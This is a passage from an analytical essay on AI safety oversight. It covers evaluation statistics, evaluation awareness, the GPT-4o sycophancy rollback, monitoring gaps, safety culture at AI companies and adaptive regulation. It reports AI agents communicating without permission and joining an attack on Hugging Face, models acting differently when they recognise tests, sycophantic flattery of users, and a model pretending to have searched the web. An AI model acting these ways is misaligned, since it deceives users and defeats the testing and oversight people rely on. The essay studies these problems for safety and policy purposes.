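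OpenAI believes its agents learned to communicate without permission because it had trained models to work in authorised teams. This is plausible, and OpenAI knows the training best, but it remains a guess until someone tests it. A researcher could do that by training two otherwise similar models, one with the teamwork tasks and one without. If the explanation were true, it would be evidence about how a permitted skill turns into forbidden behaviour in a new setting, which would be useful well beyond cybersecurity.

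Failed explanations are also worth recording. Anthropic searched its training runs for the biased reasoning it had seen in Mythos 5 and found mild versions in roughly 2–4% of episodes, with no sign that they became more common during training. For some models, the rate in training didn't match their behaviour in later tests. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. The inquiry still gives theorists evidence that counting bad behaviour in training is a weak way to predict later behaviour, though a manager might consider it a failure.

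Records should also include the agents that behaved well. A few of OpenAI's agents read the message board, judged the attack unethical and left. Most were probably copies of the same model as those that joined, so comparing what each had seen and reasoned beforehand might show why they decided differently. OpenAI still has the model in restricted storage, and rerunning it from those decision points, in proper isolation, would be a more direct test than comparing transcripts.

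## Evaluating models again after release

An investigation starts from a failure that somebody noticed. To find unnoticed failures, a developer has to test a model before release (pre-deployment evaluation) or measure and test it again while people are using it (post-deployment evaluation). Company research on testing still mostly concerns pre-deployment evaluation.

| | Test before release | Repeated evaluation in use |
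|---|---|---|
| Good at finding | Dangerous abilities, known failures, behaviour in rare situations that testers construct | Failures nobody thought to test for, changes over time, effects on users |
| Tends to miss | Uses nobody imagined, and misbehaviour the model shows only outside tests | Failures too rare for the sample or too subtle for the grader |
| Main cost | Testers, computing and a later launch, once per model | Logging, grading and staff for as long as the model is in use |
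| Who holds the data | The developer and any testers it invites | The developer and the businesses that build on its model; often nobody, if users can download the model |

### What a clean result is worth

If a model's true failure rate is p, its chance of passing all n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it passes them all, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that medical researchers use the same shortcut, called the rule of three, when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect.

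Running 10,000 tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The real number could be zero, but ruling out a rate above one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how strongly a test with no harmful outputs suggests that a model is safe, using the example of 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public benchmark. If none of the 520 answers is harmful, the odds that the model produces harmful output 0.5% of the time rather than 1% rise about fourteenfold. The odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3. A benchmark of this size is therefore useful for measuring common harms but provides very little evidence about rare ones.

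Better tests help more than longer ones. In another of Kaur's examples, with invented rates, a red team (people who try to make a model misbehave) succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt by that team is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts. But a team that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models learns nothing from failing, so a high success rate alone is a poor reason to fund a team.

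Developers also rarely fix the number of tests in advance. They test, look at the results, and stop when the numbers seem good enough, which makes the stated 95% confidence level wrong. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the chance that the next use will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it. It builds on a 1953 method that can estimate the chance that the next animal a naturalist meets will belong to an unseen species. The developer still has to draw test inputs that resemble real use, or know how they differ from it.

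### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines this assumption.

There is strong evidence that models can recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from real-use ones in a mixed set of 746. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5. Scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI beat its predecessors. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 classified 99–100% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5% of real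 conversations.

It is less clear whether models act on this awareness. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of tests. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that saying they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. Models may also recognize a test without saying so. In June 2026, Anthropic described evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's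 alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, so only the tests it fails to recognise are informative. If it recognises 99% of 10,000 tests, only 100 are informative, the bound rises to 3%, and a billion uses could include 30 million failures. That is probably too pessimistic, since models that can spot a test when asked don't always think about it unprompted. In one group of alignment tests, GPT-5.2 mentioned being evaluated in about 27% of its written reasoning. If those were the only tests it recognised, the bound would allow about 410,000 failures in a billion uses. Nobody knows where the true figure lies between these two, so a developer should publish an awareness score beside each safety result, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend.

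Some of the Claude models that attacked real systems this year had reasoned that they were in a simulation, so a test can also make a model look worse than it would be in ordinary use.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by then, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

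OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. The company released the update on the basis of the positive results, despite the testers' unease.

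More tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. The sycophancy wasn't rare, and the trial already included real users. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each beneficial-looking alone, together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

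The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see from user feedback and internal signals that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability, even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch and to announce even small updates. The commitment to block launches is probably the most important change, because staff had a warning before release but no rule requiring them to weigh it. The new sycophancy tests mostly protect against the failure that has already happened.

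### What practitioners say is missing

The broadest survey of monitoring is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in spring 2025. The workshops included 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 people from a wider group of companies, evaluators and universities. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments and excerpts from the papers into six kinds of monitoring.

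| Category | Question | Main gap or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few agreed baselines; gradual decline is hard to detect |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Little research on how users and AI systems influence each other |
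| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Little tracking of violations of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No settled measures; incident reports miss harm spread thinly over many people |

Some gaps affect all six. Practitioners lack trusted standards for monitoring methods, companies share little information, and outsiders can't see much of how a model works or what data it uses. Participants also described competitive pressure, high costs and a shortage of qualified staff.

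The survey is more useful as a list of gaps than as a ranking of them, because the number of comments on a topic depends on who attended the workshop. Its literature review stopped in June 2025, before this year's breakouts. Even so, human factors, the category that best fits the GPT-4o failure, made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, so practitioners may be running into problems that researchers have neglected.

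### Recording use as well as failures

Incident counts mean little without a record of how much people used the system. If one company's agents cause 12 incidents in 60 million sessions and another's cause four in two million, the second company's agents cause ten times as many incidents per session.

Driverless cars are the clearest real example. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes, but Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the reports aren't adjusted for miles driven. A company with more cars on the road tends to report more crashes even if its cars are safer. Researchers could compare Waymo's cars with human drivers only because Waymo supplied the mileage, which was 7.14 million miles in one study. Even that is too few to show a difference in severe crashes, which are rare enough that a comparison takes hundreds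 of millions of miles.

In their guidance, drug regulators similarly tell companies not to calculate how common a side effect is from voluntary reports, and to use the rule of three when trials found no cases, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

Most AI incident lists don't include the total number of sessions the incidents came from, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is an exception. A company that never recorded how many sessions gave an agent web access can't calculate last year's failure rate for those sessions, however well it monitors from now on. Recording the number of sessions by model version, tools and broad type of use takes little effort and reveals little about any individual. A reporting law could require companies to do this before anyone agrees on what counts as an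 incident.

### When to test again

Participants in the NIST workshops asked how often to re-evaluate a system and what should prompt a re-evaluation, but Rao and colleagues left both questions open. Four triggers seem reasonable.

| Trigger | Why it matters | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or update | Changes that look harmless alone can combine badly | The full set of tests, plus a trial on recent conversations |
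| New tools or permissions | Old data can't show how a model will use something it never had | Tests with the new tools, in isolation |
| Elapsed time | Users, their purposes and the surrounding software change | A fresh random sample of real use, with the same graders |
| An incident | The cause may be present in other models | The same scenario on every model in service, plus a search of old logs |

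Of the reasons to re-evaluate a model, elapsed time is the easiest to neglect because nobody has visibly changed anything. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that the typical category varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. Some of this variation came from changes to the models' instructions, so they treat the comparison cautiously, but it still means that testing only at launch misses a good deal.

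A company can use the rule of three in reverse to help choose how often to check a model. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, it has to check about 300,000 random conversations, or 600,000 if its grader catches only half of the failures. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have 1,000 of these failures daily. About 30,000 would occur between monthly checks, while weekly checks would cut that to 7,000 for roughly four times the grading cost. Monthly checks are fine if the failure is an odd turn of phrase, but even weekly checks are too slow if it is advice that could hurt someone, and the company then needs a monitor that reads every conversation.

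### Sampling real use without exposing users

Real conversations are the best test material because they match actual use and seldom look like tests, but they are private. Williams and colleagues tried using them to test a new model before release. They took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers later compared the counts with what happened after release. GPT-5.2 classified only 5% of these simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones.

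For disallowed content whose frequency changed substantially between models, the method predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven of 13 for OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts. But overall it did no better at predicting GPT-5.4's rates than assuming that nothing would change. It also underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web.

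For privacy reasons, the researchers also left out people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, along with temporary chats, business accounts and traffic from other companies' software. This is sensible, but it excludes much of the business and agent use where a failure could do the most damage. A company could cover those customers by running the grader inside the customers' own systems and collecting only the totals.

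### Who else can check

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes different levels of access to AI systems. A company's own staff can examine everything, invited auditors and regulators can usually see some of it, and academics, civil society groups and users can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs.

Besides probing models, outsiders can make forecasts from public data. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 using recent private data. That is accurate enough to show when a model has become much worse, and any university could make such forecasts for models from several companies. The method would probably work less well for agents, because WildChat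 contains only chat.

The developer doesn't hold all the data either. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes companies that provide a model from those that build it into a product, such as a bank's chatbot. The bank knows its customers, but the provider may not even know what the chatbot is for. Raman and colleagues want providers to disclose whom they supply, and the companies that build products to evaluate those products and publish suitable information about users. A regulator who demands logs only from the model's developer would miss much of what happens in those products.

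In one workable arrangement, an outside evaluator writes the grader, the company runs it on its own logs, and the evaluator receives only the counts. The evaluator could plant known failures to check that the company runs the grader properly. A standing arrangement like this would also address a complaint from a participant quoted by Rao and colleagues that third-party evaluations "are often one-off events".

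### Whether today's models predict tomorrow's

The most serious objection to spending heavily on feedback comes from MIRI, which argues that models too weak to take over are poor evidence about models that could. The measurements may also get worse as models improve, because newer models are better at recognising tests and many graders depend on models' written reasoning, which future models might learn to disguise. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about sudden jumps in what models can do.

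Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, give the best argument against waiting for stronger models to study evaluation awareness. Models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests, and current models "still give us a chance to study it directly." The problem would be harder and more dangerous to study in stronger models.

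Repeated evaluation can also measure how well evidence from one generation of models applies to the next. A developer could do this by publishing forecasts for each new model, based on the previous generation, and scoring them after release. Growing forecast errors would be a reason to slow down. This track record would complement research on how training generalises, which tries to explain such errors.

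This reply works if models improve in steps small enough for each one to provide a warning, but not if the first wrong forecast leads to a failure so severe that nobody can learn from it. A good record with earlier models can therefore support releasing a slightly stronger one, but it is only weak support for releasing a much stronger one.

### What only testing before release can do

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because the model ran on its own servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't do this. One NIST workshop participant called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract." Withdrawing a model also can't undo harm that a single use could cause, such as help with a biological weapon. Monitoring might reveal the harm afterwards, but only a decision before release could prevent it.

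Pre-deployment testing suits these cases because the question is whether the model can do something at all, and testers can try hard to make it do so. Kaur notes that one reproduced harmful output is strong evidence that a model is capable of it, while a clean result is almost no evidence that it isn't. A failed test is therefore a good reason to block a release, but passing isn't enough to approve one. For rare, catastrophic harms, Kaur wants release decisions to rest on evidence other than benchmarks. A developer could, for example, give access to a small vetted group first, or keep the weights private so that it can still withdraw the model.

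Testing before release also has to be safe, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Williams and colleagues kept an untested coding agent off live systems by having another model simulate its tools' responses. When the simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code and records of past tool use, GPT-5.4 did no better than chance at telling simulated sessions from real ones. Developers can therefore use realistic simulations in many tests that now connect agents to real systems.

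## Building organisations that can act on warnings

Warnings from reports, investigations and repeated tests are useful only if the people who receive them can and will act. OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the Hugging Face attack and still let the tests continue. Whether people act on a warning depends on organisational capacity and on safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine whether people raise safety concerns and whether anyone heeds them. Other industries have spent decades learning how to build and check both, so they are concrete enough to fund.

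### Lessons from reactors and shuttles

An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster. In 1991 the group defined it, roughly, as the characteristics and attitudes that ensure safety problems get the attention they deserve, ahead of everything else.

American plant operators had already founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. It sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each site and gives the site a confidential rating that affects its insurance costs. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades, but regulation and equipment also improved, so nobody can say how much the inspections contributed.

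The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. The investigation board concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights, and because they came home safely, managers came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. Engineers tried three times during the flight to get images of the damage, but managers didn't obtain them. NASA had set up a safety office after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986, but much of the office's money came from the programme it was supposed to check.

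The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a separate technical authority to grant or refuse exceptions to the shuttle's technical requirements. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Outsiders can find out who funds the safety staff and who can waive a rule more easily than they can tell whether managers value safety.

### Six things to inspect

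The table applies the same approach to an AI developer.

| Part of capacity | Indicator | How a company could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop a release | Releases that safety staff stopped or delayed in the past two years, with reasons | Count trivial delays, or exempt internal use |
| Independent reporting line | Who sets the safety lead's budget and pay, and who can dismiss them | Add a yearly briefing to the board but leave the budget with the research or product chief |
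| Internal audit | Published findings, including failures | Check only that the paperwork exists |
| Enough trained staff | Safety staff per release, and response times in unannounced drills | Relabel product staff as safety staff, or warn people about the drill |
| Protected ways to raise concerns | An outsider's anonymous staff survey, and what happened after each report | Publish a good policy and present an unused hotline as good news |
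| Follow-up of past findings | Share of findings fixed on time, with somebody else retesting the fix | Close a finding by reclassifying it as an acceptable risk |

Any one of these is fairly easy to fake, but faking several consistently is harder. For example, a company can write a perfect whistleblowing policy, but a staff survey may still show that employees are afraid to use it.

### The latest scorecard

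The broadest independent scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains. Most of the evidence was public, and five companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, using an absolute standard and no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged these grades and also scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 against 29 criteria, mostly drawn from international standards.

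| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Whistleblowing policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | 5.6 |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | D- | F | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.5 |
| xAI | F | F | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 0.0 |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.5 |

The grades are a reasonable guide to what companies have written down and published. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and may undervalue safety culture because it is hard to measure. A low grade can therefore mean either bad practice or too little disclosure, and reviewers disagreed about how to treat companies with almost nothing to assess. The index also gives companies credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call, organised by the institute, to prohibit superintelligence. Those indicators measure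 cooperation and political position more than the capacity to act on warnings.

The evidence also dates quickly. The index collected it up to 3 June. It listed the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among OpenAI's safety teams, and Johannes Heidecke as head of safety systems. Heidecke had left by mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), and OpenAI had disbanded the team, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Anyone using the grades to make a decision should check what has changed since 3 June.

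### The six parts at the leading companies

The details collected for the index are more useful than the grades. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence before a release, but company leaders can override it, and a committee of the board can reverse their decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, approve the reports that decisions are based on. The board and an outside trust need to approve them only when a major reason for going ahead is that competitors pose a similar risk. The Future of Life Institute couldn't establish which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the wishes of its executives.

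A veto over releases would not have prevented this summer's break-in at Hugging Face, because the main model involved was internal. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished their work only after staff were using the model widely. The veto therefore has to cover training, testing and internal use as well.

OpenAI has changed its reporting lines in the opposite direction from the one the Columbia board recommended. It merged safety with research under Mia Glaese, who reports to the chief research officer, as the newsletter aidatumpoint explains in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. The case for the merger, quoted by The Next Web, is that it gives safety a "more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". That could be true, since a safety team that hears about a model late has little influence over it. But someone whose job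 is to produce better models now settles disputes between safety and speed.

AI companies' plans for auditing their safety practices are limited. Anthropic has promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its procedures. OpenAI's framework provides for outside audits of security controls. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe no audit of their safety frameworks.

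Staffing is even harder to check. The institute asked how many technical staff worked in each safety team, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Even a reliable number would need to be compared with the workload, because if a company doubles its safety staff and triples its releases, each release gets a third less staff time. OpenAI's chief research officer wrote in the memo announcing the merger that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened greatly.

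Policies for raising concerns have improved. Anthropic lets staff report anonymously and exchange messages with investigators without revealing who they are, and OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within seven days. But none of the nine companies assessed scored points for watching for retaliation after an investigation ends, or for measuring whether its reporting system works. Meta's policy scored fairly well while the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director, who faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

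Disputed dismissals are difficult to interpret from outside. OpenAI fired an executive in January, citing sexual discrimination, after she opposed a planned erotica feature. As a better test, the institute suggests an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. No company has published a survey with that result.

The public evidence on how companies follow up past findings is mostly of failures, such as OpenAI's incomplete repair in early July. Companies could publish a list of unresolved findings with deadlines, as many auditors require of their clients.

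### A pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out within four years how to align systems much smarter than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, a generous budget for a project that aimed to solve alignment rather than manage it.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left. Leike said on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and never came close to providing the share it had promised.

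The pledge was easy to break because nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the company was keeping it. It had no yearly schedule, and many people took it to mean 20% of all OpenAI's computing, which would have been far more than the company had promised as it grew. A checkable pledge would specify the total that the percentage applies to and the period it covers, and an auditor would publish the computing hours used each quarter.

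OpenAI has since closed its AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams too. Closing a team doesn't always mean less work gets done, because its staff may move elsewhere in the company, so a funder or regulator should ask what happened to the staff and their computing power.

### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026). He said neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly (Huamani, 2026). He left two months before his shares would have vested (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), so it's hard to accuse him of acting for money.

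Evan Hubinger, a leader of Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him as saying that Anthropic is trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan for developing AI more cautiously, according to a Ukrainian report (Syzov, 2026).

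David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company in October. He argued in an essay for The Atlantic that OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and fixing problems afterwards "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wants AI companies to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

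Coxon mainly objects to what the companies are trying to build, so better audits or reporting lines wouldn't satisfy him. Robinson objects to how OpenAI works, which those measures could improve. Robinson's complaint about sprinting from one launch to the next matches the memo on shorter release cycles, which makes it more credible than if it rested on a resignation letter alone.

Two departures from companies with thousands of staff are a small sample. The number of public resignations is a poor way to compare companies, because a company that frightens its staff may have fewer. Comparing annual turnover among safety staff with turnover among other researchers would be fairer.

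### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise.

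Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in a post the same day:

- Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which was too little to show that the risk was high but enough to rule out calling it low.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. The research organisation RAND has described the security needed against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

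Anthropic argued that if it paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds a published roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic says are not "hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

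Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One reviewer for the safety index said the retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The reviewers also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pause commitments. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), takes this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it.

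Anthropic's best reason for changing its policy is that the tests are ambiguous, because a promise to stop at a line is worth little if nobody can tell where the line is. But ambiguity is also a reason to stop earlier, and Anthropic says it did apply the stricter safeguards when it was unsure. The argument about competitors is weaker, because a company can use it whenever a promise becomes hard to keep. Anthropic's own account also includes evidence for the old policy, which pushed its staff to build better filters to block help with biological weapons. Public goals may create some of the same pressure, but missing one doesn't stop a launch.

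Revising the policy openly was better than quietly ignoring it, but a company that can rewrite its own commitment has only stated an intention. Three further versions took effect by the end of May. The next commitment would be more credible if any weakening required the outside trust's consent and several months' notice.

### What outside money can and can't change

Outside funding can help most where AI companies now pay for their own scrutiny. The safety index found that payments from developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, limit the independence of outside testers. A foundation could pay testers and auditors instead, and train more of them. The OpenAI Foundation plans to support independent testing, but it controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it, so other funders should pay for tests of OpenAI's models.

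Staff protections are also fairly cheap. A fund could pay for lawyers and a few months' salary for people who report a danger, and a neutral body could survey safety staff at several companies without asking the companies' permission. People with strong opinions would be more likely to respond, but repeated surveys would show whether things were getting better or worse. Philanthropy can't replace the shares that someone like Coxon gives up, but companies could reduce the loss by letting shares vest in smaller, more frequent amounts.

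Sociologists have argued since the 1980s about whether well-run organisations can keep complex, tightly linked systems safe or whether accidents are inevitable. A few researchers working inside AI companies and observing how people handle alerts and launch decisions would help show which lessons from other industries apply to AI. Funders should also pay for the upkeep of existing projects. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard project that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported in 2025, was last updated that September, according to the Future of Life Institute.

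Company leaders can give a safety lead the power to stop a launch, change who the safety lead reports to, or slow the release schedule. A law with penalties can also do these things, but a grant can't. Six companies have promised the White House that they will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, but the accord is voluntary. A funder who wants to strengthen the authority of safety staff should therefore pay for model audit contracts and drafting help for legislators, and offer training only to companies that have already given their safety staff some power.

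### Can a good organisation manage what nobody understands?

Someone who holds the solution view can object that nuclear and aerospace organisations work because their engineers know what the parts should do, can calculate safety margins and know which state is safe. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is by a physicist who spent six years at an engineering firm whose staff built things like missile guidance systems. The physicist thinks that people trying to write comparable specifications for AGI (AI that can match people at most tasks) are wasting their time, but also thinks there is a valid criticism of OpenAI and the other companies racing to build it.

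Chernobyl supports the objection. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, a flaw in the control rods made the reactor's power rise. They didn't know about the flaw, so a more careful crew with full authority to stop could have pressed the same button. Hubinger's admission suggests that a superintelligent system might put its operators in a similar position, even at the company with the best grade in the index.

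Engineers had noticed the control rod problem at another Soviet plant, Ignalina, in 1983. The designers told other plants about it, but nobody fixed it before the Chernobyl accident three years later. Knowing about the problem didn't help without an organisation that would act on it. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a related problem, because the company reportedly denied it the computing power it needed even to look for a solution.

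Developers can still stop today's models. OpenAI's staff switched off a test on 27 June without needing a theory of how training produces goals, so money spent on the authority to stop models is useful now. That spending becomes less useful as models get better at evading control, and it can't replace research into what they will do. If developers ever have reason to think they couldn't shut a system down, the remaining safeguard is not to build it, which also requires an organisation able to make that decision while its competitors carry on.

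## Writing rules that can be revised

A law can hold every competitor to the same rule, which no company can do on its own. But legislators have to write it before anyone knows how the next generation of models will fail. People who take the management view usually propose adaptive regulation, in which officials set a rule expecting to change it, gather evidence on how it works, and review and revise it on a schedule.

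Governments promise to revisit their rules much more often than they do it. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for US programmes that met two conditions: a prior commitment to reconsider the policy from scratch, and a systematic effort to collect new facts in time for that review. They found 32 federal initiatives that looked promising, but only five qualified. Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that any agency had kept one. Other agencies changed rules without gathering evidence, or gathered evidence but left the rules as they were. The highway safety agency published a series of studies of its own rules, but its staff knew of no case where anyone had used them to adjust a rule.

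Every US president since the 1970s has called for reviews of old rules, but progress has been slow, according to Bennear and Wiener (2021) in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*. They partly blame a mismatch between the institutions and the goals of review, which they divide into rule relevance, rule improvement and regulatory learning. Removing obsolete rules is a different job from checking whether the predictions behind a rule came true. For AI, regulatory learning probably matters most, because so many of the numbers in current laws are guesses.

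### How the US regulates soot

The best-developed example is the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) limits on particles in the air. In 1977 Congress required the agency to re-examine the science behind its main air quality standards every five years. EPA research staff start each cycle by summarising studies of a pollutant's health effects, and a committee of outside scientists checks the summary. Policy officials then consider whether to recommend a new limit, and the head of the agency decides.

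The reviews changed what the EPA measured as well as how strict it was. Its early standards covered all airborne particles and were aimed mostly at visible black smoke. When studies linked ill health most strongly to smaller particles, the EPA switched to particles under 10 micrometres across, and later set limits for those under 2.5. Without the reviews, it might have kept measuring the wrong thing for much longer. McCray and colleagues cite an estimate that controlling these particles accounts for about two-thirds of the measured benefits of all US federal regulation.

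Congress required the EPA to carry out the reviews, and the survey found no agency that had enthusiastically volunteered for them. Congress also gave the EPA more research money than it had requested, for a ten-year programme timed to the coming reviews. The people who assessed the evidence were somewhat separate from those who set the limits, as in all five successful programmes. The EPA still missed its deadlines, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to. Monitors across the country also gave the EPA a record of particle levels, but nobody has an equivalent record of how often AI agents exceed their instructions.

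Regular revision depends on funding as much as on a schedule. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, used to update recommended vitamin and mineral intakes about every five years. They lost their core funding for this in the mid-1990s, and by 2010 a review happened only when enough sponsors agreed to pay for it.

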